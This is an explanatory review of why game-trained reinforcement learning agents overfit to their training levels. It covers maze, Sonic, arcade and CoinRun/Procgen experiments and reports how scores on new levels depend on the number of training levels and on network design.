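# Why game-trained reinforcement learning agents fail to generalise to new levels and visual variations

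## How game-playing agents are trained and how generalisation is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarding actions become more likely. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and video games have long been a standard way to test it. The trained program, called an agent, sees the game screen and chooses which button to press. Agents have beaten skilled humans at a number of games, but *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) states that agents that have mastered ten levels of a game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh. This is usually called overfitting, which means that an agent does well on its training levels in ways that do not work on others. How badly an agent appears to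 fail depends a good deal on how researchers train it and what they test it on.

### From the screen to a button press

Atari 2600 games, the classic benchmark, produce images of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) turned each image grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They made the crop square only because their graphics-card code expected square inputs. They then stacked the last four images, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Procgen, a later suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, supplies single colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

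These pixels go into a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds wherever a particular local pattern appears. Early filters detect features such as edges, and later ones detect combinations of those features. The last layers combine the responses from across the screen and output one number per available action. If the network represents a policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation, a final step converts these numbers into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them.

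Nature-CNN, the smaller of two such networks that recur throughout this research, is named after the journal that published the best-known Atari results. According to a code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, then a layer of 512 units, then one output per action. These sizes imply roughly 78,000 weights in the filters and 1.6 million in the 512-unit layer, so nearly all of the network's weights are each tied to one region of the screen.

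*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) used the larger network, IMPALA-CNN, to train single agents on many tasks at once. IMPALA-CNN has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters, while the shallow network it was compared with has 2 layers and 1.2 million parameters, so they differ mostly in depth. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that Procgen studies still use, which has three sequences with 16, 32 and 32 filters per layer. Each sequence has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that halves the resolution, and two residual blocks, which are pairs of layers whose output the network adds to their input.

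After each action, the game returns a new image and a reward. In Atari the reward is the change in score, and in CoinRun, a simple platform game, it is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, meaning one playthrough from start to finish. During training, most algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The learning algorithm then calculates which direction to change each weight in the network to improve its objective, and moves all the weights a small step that way. The agent continues playing with the new weights, and the cycle repeats for tens or hundreds of millions of steps.

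### What PPO and DQN optimise

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy directly. It needs a value function, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation, which usually comes from a second output of the same network. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of an action measures how much better things went after it than the value function predicted. PPO raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but only within limits. With $r_t(\theta)$ as the action's probability under the new weights $\theta$ divided by its probability under the old ones, the algorithm maximises the average of

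$$\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for making a good action more likely once its probability has risen by 20%, or for making a bad action less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%. This lets the algorithm train on the same batch of play several times without ruining the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The objective has two other terms, one that penalises errors in the value function and one that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices.

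The Deep Q-Network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues has no action probabilities to adjust. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. If such an estimate is right, it should equal the reward $r$ that follows plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. Training therefore shrinks the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target

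$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a share of actions it chooses at random to explore. In the 2013 experiments, that share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. DQN also stores recent play, a million frames in those experiments, and learns from random samples of it because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data.

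Both objectives average only over situations that came up in training, so levels the agent has not played do not count towards them. A habit that works only in the training situations can earn as much reward as a skill that would work anywhere, and the update rule treats the two the same.

### A game as a family of levels

To measure generalisation, researchers need a description of a game that covers more than one level. A single level can be described as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which consists of situations, actions, a rule for which situation follows which, a rule for rewards, and a starting point. A game with many levels also needs a label that specifies which level is being played. The label stays the same throughout an episode and may change when the next one begins.

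*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) organises the field around the contextual Markov decision process, which represents a game with all its levels. Each level has a label called the context, $c$. In games that use procedural generation, where an algorithm builds the levels, the context is the seed, the number from which the algorithm builds a particular level. Each Procgen game is one contextual Markov decision process, and the agent sees the images but not the seed.

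Suppose $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on level $c$. Averaging over a set of levels $C$ gives

$$R(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

and the generalisation gap is the average on the training levels minus the average on the test levels:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{test}})$$

In the usual Procgen set-up, $C_{\mathrm{train}}$ is a fixed set of 200 seeds on the easy setting or 500 on the hard one, and $C_{\mathrm{test}}$ is every level the generator can build. The test set includes the training levels, but they are a negligible fraction of it. CoinRun, for instance, has $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so a randomly chosen level is almost certainly held out, meaning the agent never saw it in training. Researchers estimate the averages by having the agent play, and Trumpp and colleagues ran 2,500 episodes per policy,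 each on a freshly sampled level.

A small generalisation gap does not mean that an agent plays new levels well. Suppose one agent averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on the full distribution, while another averages 4 on both. The second agent has no gap but plays new levels worse. An agent that presses buttons at random also has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap alongside the test score, not instead of it. They consider the gap useful when assurance matters most, because a small gap means that performance in training was a fair forecast of performance afterwards.

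### What can be new about a test

A "new level" can differ from the training levels in layout, appearance or rules, and each kind of change poses a different challenge. A new layout puts platforms, walls and enemies in other places, so the agent has to press different buttons in a different order, but it needs the same skills. A new appearance changes only how the game is drawn, for example its colours, textures or background. The right button in each situation stays the same, so any loss in performance comes from how the network reads the image. New rules change what actions do or what earns reward. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization (2025)*, for example, uses contexts that set physical properties such as gravity and friction. An action that was right in training may now be wrong, and the change may not be visible on screen. If the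 reward changes, the agent often needs some indication of the new goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well in every version.

Benchmarks do not cover these kinds of variation evenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting situation (which includes layout), 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute the imbalance to engineering, because rearranging or redrawing objects is generally easier than building a game engine with adjustable physics. Many environments also vary several things at once. A new Procgen seed changes both layout and appearance, so a poor score on held-out Procgen levels is not enough to tell which change caused it.

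How much the test levels differ from the training levels also matters. In the Procgen protocol, the same generator produces both sets, so training and test levels are random draws from the same distribution. A harder test uses levels of another kind, such as ones with a background that never appeared in training or more enemies than any training level had. Where researchers can set each feature by hand, they can also create intermediate tests. For example, an agent might train on red enemies in caves and blue enemies in forests, then be tested on red enemies in forests, where both features are familiar but their combination is new. Researchers can't run such tests with a generator that takes only a seed. Kirk and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of purely seed-based benchmarks, in which the experimenter's only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on.

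Tests of generalisation also differ in whether the agent can practise on the new material before it is scored. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays something new with its weights frozen. An agent with a memory may still adjust its behaviour during an episode, but it gets no second attempt to learn from. Other tests allow practice first. A benchmark built on *Sonic the Hedgehog*, for example, permitted 1 million steps of practice on the test levels. The resulting score depends on both what the agent carried over from training and how fast it learns, so an agent that carried over nothing usable can still do well by learning quickly. Results from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, even when both are called generalisation.

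### Why Atari scores hid the problem

For years, the field's main benchmark could not measure generalisation. In 2015 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published DQN results on 49 Atari games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level on more than half. DQN used the same network design and settings for every game, but Espeholt and colleagues noted that researchers in this period mostly trained a separate agent for each task. They then scored each agent on the game it had trained on. When the training and test levels are identical, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, however well the agent plays. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's post announcing CoinRun, compared this practice to testing on the training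 set in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and is normally tested on a separate set.

Researchers did worry about one form of memorisation, in which an agent repeats a fixed sequence of button presses. This can work on the Atari console because it has no source of randomness, so a game always starts in the same state and the same presses always lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with the Brute, an algorithm that records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with occasional random changes to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

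Random starts were an early countermeasure. The experimenter lets a random number of steps pass without any input before the agent takes over, or drops the agent into a position from a human's game. Either way, a single memorised sequence no longer fits every episode. Machado and colleagues thought this too weak, because everything after the start remains predictable and methods like the Brute still do well. (In the game Freeway the idle steps have no effect at all.) They proposed sticky actions instead: at every step there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the previous action and ignores the new one. A fixed list of button presses soon falls out of step, while an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. They ran each algorithm for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, with these average scores near the end of training:

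| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapse while DQN's barely change, so DQN does not need a memorised sequence of actions to reach its scores. However, the DQN agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so the comparison does not show how much an agent trained without randomness relies on such a sequence. *Dopamine (2018)*, a software framework for such experiments, followed the recommendation and turned sticky actions on by default.

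Sticky actions also leave the layout, colours and rules unchanged. Cobbe and colleagues argued in the Procgen paper that such measures address the problem only superficially, because agents still repeatedly encounter nearly identical situations. To imitate Atari games, they trained agents on one fixed sequence of generated levels. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on a shuffled sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

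## First experiments with held-out levels: mazes, Sonic and small arcade games

In 2018 three groups of researchers trained agents on one set of levels and tested them on another. One group used small grid mazes, another used *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and the third used simple arcade games with level generators. All three found that performance in training was a poor predictor of performance on new levels. Their scores are not comparable because their tests measured different things.

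### Memorising mazes

For *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a game that could produce as many levels as they wanted. The agent walks around a grid containing five objects. Two are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the last is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point if it runs out of time after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it bumps into a wall. A perfect episode scores 2.1, while an untrained agent moving at random scores below zero on average. The simplest version is a room of 9 by 9 squares with no obstacles. The harder versions are 13 by 13 and contain either scattered blocks or walls that form tunnels.

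In this game, the agent's input has separate layers for the walls, each object and the agent's own position, instead of an ordinary picture. The network never has to learn what a wall or a bomb looks like, so any failure on a new maze is due to the new layout rather than a new appearance.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on a separate pool. They used A3C, an algorithm that, like PPO, trains a policy and a value function together. For each setting they ran 20 training jobs with varied network designs and averaged the three that did best in training. Convolutional networks scored as follows in the empty room:

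| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, held-out | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent played its training mazes perfectly, so training scores could not show which agents would do well on new mazes. Agents trained on ten mazes scored below zero on new ones. The gap between training and test scores nearly closed with 1,000 training mazes and disappeared with 10,000. Tunnel mazes were harder, and agents needed more than 1,000 training levels to reach that point.

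The random rewards test how much the networks can memorise. In each maze, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of 50%, then kept those signs fixed for that maze. A diamond might earn the agent a point in one maze and lose it a point in the next, and nothing in the input indicates which. An agent can only score well by recognising the maze and remembering which objects earn points. The agents did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes and partly for 10,000. Their scores on held-out mazes stayed below zero because there was no general rule to learn.

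So these networks can memorise a thousand mazes, but they don't necessarily do so when a general rule is available. The same kind of network scored 2.0 on new mazes after training on 1,000 normal ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried larger convolutional networks, which memorised more of the 10,000 random-reward mazes, raising the training score from 1.2 to 1.6. The extra capacity to memorise did no harm here, as the larger networks still scored 2.1 on new mazes with normal rewards.

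The type of network mattered more. After training on 1,000 normal mazes, fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every position on the grid, scored 1.6 on new mazes, while convolutional networks scored 2.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional networks applying the same filters everywhere, which suits a game where a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies.

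### Why sticky actions and random starts missed the problem

Sticky actions and random starts, the usual safeguards against memorisation in Atari games, did little to prevent it in these mazes. When Zhang and colleagues added them to training, scores on held-out mazes improved slightly, but agents in the empty room could still learn the random-reward mazes almost perfectly. In the block mazes, using both made it harder for agents to memorise a large number of random-reward levels, though serious overfitting remained.

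The safeguards also worked badly as a check after training. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained without added randomness on their training mazes, this time with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the empty room, agents that failed on held-out mazes still scored highly.

This is because the agents had learned something closer to a lookup table from positions to actions than to the memorised list of button presses that the Brute uses in Atari games. A sticky action moves the agent to a neighbouring square, which it has probably visited before through the randomness in its own choices, so it carries on from there. One agent trained on ten mazes reached nearly the maximum score with 99% stickiness. The game almost always carried out the action the agent had chosen one step earlier, but one step rarely makes much difference to which way the agent should go.

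Random starts are a bigger disturbance, and they did reveal memorisation in some agents. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent on ten mazes, and it solved one of them perfectly from the usual start. When it started from a different square in the same maze, it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out. But another agent, trained on 1,000 random-reward mazes, did well from new starting squares. It had learned to get around mazes in general but had memorised which objects to collect in each one, so random starts couldn't reveal that its knowledge of the objects was useless in other mazes. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. They recommend keeping separate test levels even when a game has randomness of its own.

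Agents may also score poorly on new mazes because they don't use what they have already seen of them. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained agents on up to 1,000 first-person mazes and tested them on 100 others. An agent had to find a goal, then return to it as often as possible from new starting points. Average reward on the unseen mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat. To test whether agents remembered the way, they divided the time taken to find the goal first by the average time taken to find it again, so a ratio above 1 meant that agents returned faster. Agents trained and tested on a single maze generally had ratios above 1. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes showed no sign of using what they had seen of an unseen maze.

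Dhiman and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer the skill to unseen maps. That seems a little too strong, because the same agents also scored close to 1 on ten mazes from their training set. Apparently they never learned to remember the way, at least when they had to deal with many mazes.

### Sonic, with practice on the test levels

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used commercial games in *Gotta Learn Fast*, so they could only work with levels the games' designers had made. They took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, using 47 for training and holding out 11. The games consist of zones with their own textures and objects, and most zones contain several "acts" that share them. Each held-out level is a single act from one of these zones, so the test levels have mostly familiar textures and objects in an unfamiliar layout. An agent earns up to 9,000 points for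 getting to the right-hand end of a level and up to 1,000 more for doing it quickly.

Agents can practise on each test level for 1 million steps, which is about 18 hours of play according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the announcement of a competition based on the benchmark. The official score is the average return over all episodes in that period, so it measures fast adaptation rather than zero-shot play.

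Nichol and colleagues compared PPO with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They ran each algorithm on the test levels both from scratch and after joint pre-training, in which a single network learned to play all the training levels. They also tested four people, who had two hours to practise on the training levels and one hour on each test level.

| Player | Average score during practice | Score at the end of practice |
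|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, pre-trained | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, pre-trained | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Humans | 7,438 | – |

Pre-training doubled PPO's score, so learning on the other levels clearly helped. The benefit for Rainbow is doubtful, because the gain during practice is small enough to come from variation between runs, and by the end the pre-trained agents were no better than agents trained from scratch.

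JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", is a script that has no neural network and doesn't use the screen image. It holds right for 100 steps at a time, with occasional jumps, and if the reward has stopped rising it goes left for 70 steps before trying again. After each episode it saves the button sequence up to the point of highest reward. It replays its best sequence in a quarter of episodes at first, then more and more often, until it does so in every episode in the last quarter of the practice period. Because the game is partly random, JERK keeps a running average of each sequence's reward.

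This script beat PPO from scratch and reached 61% of the score of the best learning agent. On three of the 11 levels, it beat every neural network in the comparison. A respectable Sonic score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to interpret the screen, and weaker still that it has learned something general about Sonic. JERK is also programmed in advance to favour going right and jumping. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge this, crediting its score to perfect memory and exploration tailored to the game.

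Replaying sequences worked even though the benchmark includes a form of sticky actions, which had ruined the Brute's scores on Atari. The Sonic version is milder, since it only delays a new action by one frame, a quarter of the time. This probably has little effect on a sequence of mostly holding right.

Nichol and colleagues also measured zero-shot scores at intervals during PPO's pre-training. The scores rose in the first few million steps and then barely improved, although pre-training continued for hundreds of millions. After about 50 million steps, further progress on the training levels no longer improved scores on the test levels, even when the agent could practise on them. Nichol and colleagues take this as the point where overfitting begins. The pre-trained network was also far from mastering its training levels. It averaged 5,084 points on them, with about 9,900 on the best and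 1,100 on the worst, so some of the gap between the agents and the human players comes from failing to learn Sonic in the first place.

The competition gave further reason not to treat these scores as a measure of transfer. According to the results of OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, published in June 2018, 229 teams submitted entries, and OpenAI tested the top ten on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The winners scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 with an improved version of pre-trained PPO. The second-place team scored 4,446 with a well-tuned Rainbow that learned each level from scratch, after finding that joint pre-training made its agent worse. Although this agent carried over nothing from other levels, it outscored OpenAI's own pre-trained PPO, which reached 4,070.

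### Arcade games with generated levels

The General Video Game AI framework is a collection of over 160 simple games whose levels are plain text grids, with one character per object. This format makes new levels easy to produce. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four of the games:

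- In Zelda, the player finds a key and reaches a door while avoiding or killing enemies.
- In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers.
- In Boulderdash, the player collects gems in a cave with falling boulders.
- In Solarfox, the player's ship never stops moving and collects gems under fire.

Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Higher settings add enemies or other objects, complicate the layout and, in some games, enlarge the playable area. The agents saw the pixels of the whole map and learned with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Justesen and colleagues compared training on one human-made level, on four human-made levels, on generated levels of fixed difficulty, and on generated levels of rising difficulty. Agents trained on generated levels got a new level every episode. In the rising scheme, called Progressive PCG (procedural content generation), difficulty starts at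 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss.

They ran all of these training schemes only on Zelda. After 60 million steps, the average scores were as follows, with an asterisk where the agent had trained on the test level:

| Training | Generated levels, difficulty 1 | Human-made level 0 | Human-made level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
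| Human-made level 0 | 0.51 | 6.97* | −0.58 |
| Human-made level 4 | 0.07 | −0.51 | 5.93* |
| Human-made levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | 6.95* | 1.91 |
| Generated, fixed difficulty of 1 | 3.56 | 2.40 | −0.62 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| Maximum possible | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Agents trained on one level often did worse on other levels than an agent pressing buttons at random. Training on four levels helped a little. Agents trained on generated levels could handle new levels from the same generator, although they still fell well short of the maximum.

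Rising difficulty helped most clearly in Frogs. Agents that trained on the hardest levels from the start learned nothing in 40 million steps, presumably because they never won and so got no reward. With rising difficulty, agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels. In Zelda the advantage was small and had almost disappeared after 100 million steps (4.51 against 4.38). In Boulderdash rising difficulty lowered scores, because the agents kept dying once boulders and enemies appeared. Their difficulty never rose above 0.2, and they scored 4.86 points on the hardest generated levels, against 8.32 for agents trained at full difficulty throughout. Progressive PCG is an early example of choosing training levels to suit the agent, an idea that later methods developed much further.

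### Overfitting to the generator

An agent that gets a new level every episode can't rely on memorising individual levels, but it can still come to depend on whatever the generator's levels have in common. For instance, if a generator never puts a river next to the starting point, the agent never practises starting beside one. Tests on held-out levels from the same generator won't detect this dependence, because those levels share the same patterns. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting on a higher level, to the distribution of generated levels.

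In Frogs, agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-made ones. In Zelda, every agent trained on generated levels failed on human-made level 4, scoring at most 0.96 after 60 million steps. Agents trained on just four human-made levels scored 1.91 on it. Training on those four levels therefore worked better here than training on an unlimited supply of generated ones, although this is one level in one game.

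Solarfox went the other way. Agents that trained on its hardest generated levels got 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the five human-made ones, so their skill carried over nearly intact. (Justesen and colleagues had completed only one training run for this result.)

To find out why the games differed, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and used principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to place them on a two-dimensional map with the human-made levels. In Boulderdash, every human-made level lay far from the generated ones. In Frogs, only one did, and it has a river on the starting row, which the generator can't produce. Distance on the map explains only part of the pattern. The agents also failed on the other four Frogs levels, which lay near a group of generated ones, and the researchers could not identify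 why. In Zelda, no human-made level stood apart, yet the agents still failed on level 4.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in robot navigation, with larger samples. In *Beyond Specialization*, they used PPO to train simulated robots with a laser distance sensor to reach a goal on maps from four generators, then tested each policy on 1,000 new maps per generator. Policies trained on open spaces with scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but only 3.3% of mazes, where they nearly always crashed. Policies trained on mazes transferred much better, succeeding on 84.6% of the open maps.

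Robots trained on all four generators at once had an average success rate of 91.5%, and did almost as well on each type of map as the specialist for that type. But every test map came from a generator they had trained on, so this doesn't show that they had avoided overfitting to the generators. Testing them on maps from a fifth generator would have been harder.

### What small level sets and simple mazes left open

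In all three of the 2018 studies, agents could play their training levels perfectly, or keep getting better at them, without improving on levels they had not seen. None of the studies established how many training levels a visually rich game would need. Nichol and colleagues used 47 levels, while Justesen and colleagues used either five human-made levels per game or a new level every episode, with nothing in between. Zhang and colleagues varied the number, but their network did not have to interpret images, and the number of levels needed differed even between an empty room and a tunnel maze. In another maze game, which shows only the agent's immediate surroundings, Cobbe and colleagues later found a clear gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels even after 16,000 training levels.

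Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, returned to Zelda, Boulderdash and Solarfox and argued that agents failed on new levels partly because they were given a fixed view of the whole map. With such a view, the network has to find the player's small character on the screen before it can work out what is nearby. The researchers centred the image on the character, rotated it to match the direction the character was facing and cropped it to the immediate surroundings. Agents then did better on unseen levels, even after training on only five levels.

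The fixed view can't be the whole explanation, because Cobbe and colleagues also found overfitting in CoinRun, where the view is already centred on the agent. In a simplified Zelda used by Ye and colleagues, the key and door were always on the left in training and on the right in testing, and the agents learned to go left. Rotating the image should have hidden which way was left, but the agents worked it out from the rotated pixels of the player's character, so Ye and colleagues had to replace the character with a plain square.

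## How many training levels are enough: CoinRun and Procgen

The 2018 experiments did not show how many training levels a game with ordinary graphics would need. To find out, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents in the same way and for the same length of time on different numbers of levels, then tested every agent on levels it had never played. They began with CoinRun and two related games, and later extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen.

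### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie in between, and touching any of them kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. (Because the coin is always in the same place, a high score doesn't show whether an agent looks for coins or just runs right, which later experiments tested.)

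For each level, the generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Two small squares in the corner of the image show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, so the agent can judge its motion from a single image.

Cobbe and colleagues deliberately kept CoinRun simple. With enough training on enough levels, their algorithms learn to play nearly all of its levels well, so if an agent does badly on new levels, the cause is its training rather than the game's difficulty.

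The CoinRun experiment used eight training sets, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth condition with an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels in its training set. The whole experiment was repeated five times with freshly generated training sets, and each agent was scored over 10,000 episodes with no practice on the test levels.

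An episode lasts about 100 steps, so each agent played roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels played each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 160 times. An agent with an unlimited supply of levels almost never saw the same one twice. In the post announcing CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues put the number of repeats at "thousands to millions", which is too high for runs of this length.

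The table shows the percentage of levels solved, and the gap in percentage points:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
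| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

Among the Nature-CNN agents in the table, those trained on 100 levels have the highest training score and the lowest score on new levels. Ranking all the Nature-CNN agents by training score gives almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on new levels.

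The gap can shrink because agents solve more new levels or because they solve fewer training levels. Both happened with Nature-CNN. Its gap fell by 27.74 points between 100 and 8,000 training levels, with 17.23 points coming from better play on new levels and 10.51 from worse play on training levels. IMPALA-CNN's gap fell by 30.98 points between 100 and 4,000 training levels, and all but 1.69 of those points came from better play on new levels.

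With 100 training levels, there was so little variety to learn from that IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN did equally well on new levels. From 500 levels on, IMPALA-CNN was clearly ahead. After training on 2,000 levels, it solved more new levels than Nature-CNN did after training on an unlimited supply. The number of levels needed for CoinRun therefore depends on the network. IMPALA-CNN nearly closed the gap between its performance on training levels and new levels with 4,000 training levels, while Nature-CNN needed 16,000 to get equally close. Cobbe and colleagues also found that several forms of regularisation narrowed the gap for agents trained on 500 levels.

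### What an agent learns from 100 levels

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, repeated the experiment with a different network, which has five convolutional layers, and with up to 100,000 levels. They trained two agents for each number of levels. All of the agents solved more than 99% of their training levels, and these were their results on new ones:

| Training levels | New levels solved, first agent (%) | New levels solved, second agent (%) |
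|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81 | 64.13 |
| 300 | 66.95 | 67.64 |
| 1,000 | 74.93 | 73.46 |
| 3,000 | 89.87 | 90.36 |
| 10,000 | 97.53 | 97.44 |
| 30,000 | 98.66 | 98.89 |
| 100,000 | 99.25 | 99.35 |

The curve has much the same shape as the one for IMPALA-CNN, with the largest improvement between 1,000 and 3,000 levels. Agents trained on 10,000 levels still failed on about 2.5% of new levels, compared with about 0.7% for agents trained on 100,000.

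Hilton and colleagues also examined which parts of the image affected the agents' value functions. In CoinRun, the value function in effect estimates the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it takes. In an agent trained on many different levels, this estimate depended on things that matter in the game, such as saws, enemies and the coin. In an agent trained on 100 levels, it rose smoothly as the level went on and depended on irrelevant background objects. This suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained in each level and used the background to tell where it was. This method gives accurate estimates on familiar levels but fails on new ones, where the same background object can appear anywhere.

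To see whether this pattern was general, two of the researchers judged whether the features they found in each network made sense, for instance by consistently picking out the same kind of object. They accepted 4% to 53% of features in the agents trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so they describe the results as mainly illustrative.

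### Two games that need memory

CoinRun agents can play well by reacting to what is on screen. Cobbe and colleagues built two more games that require agents to explore and remember where they have been, and gave the agents an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next. Both experiments used IMPALA-CNN and three runs per condition.

CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins across the platforms of a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Because the game is much harder than CoinRun, the agents trained for 2 billion steps. Their average scores were:

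| Training levels | Training | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

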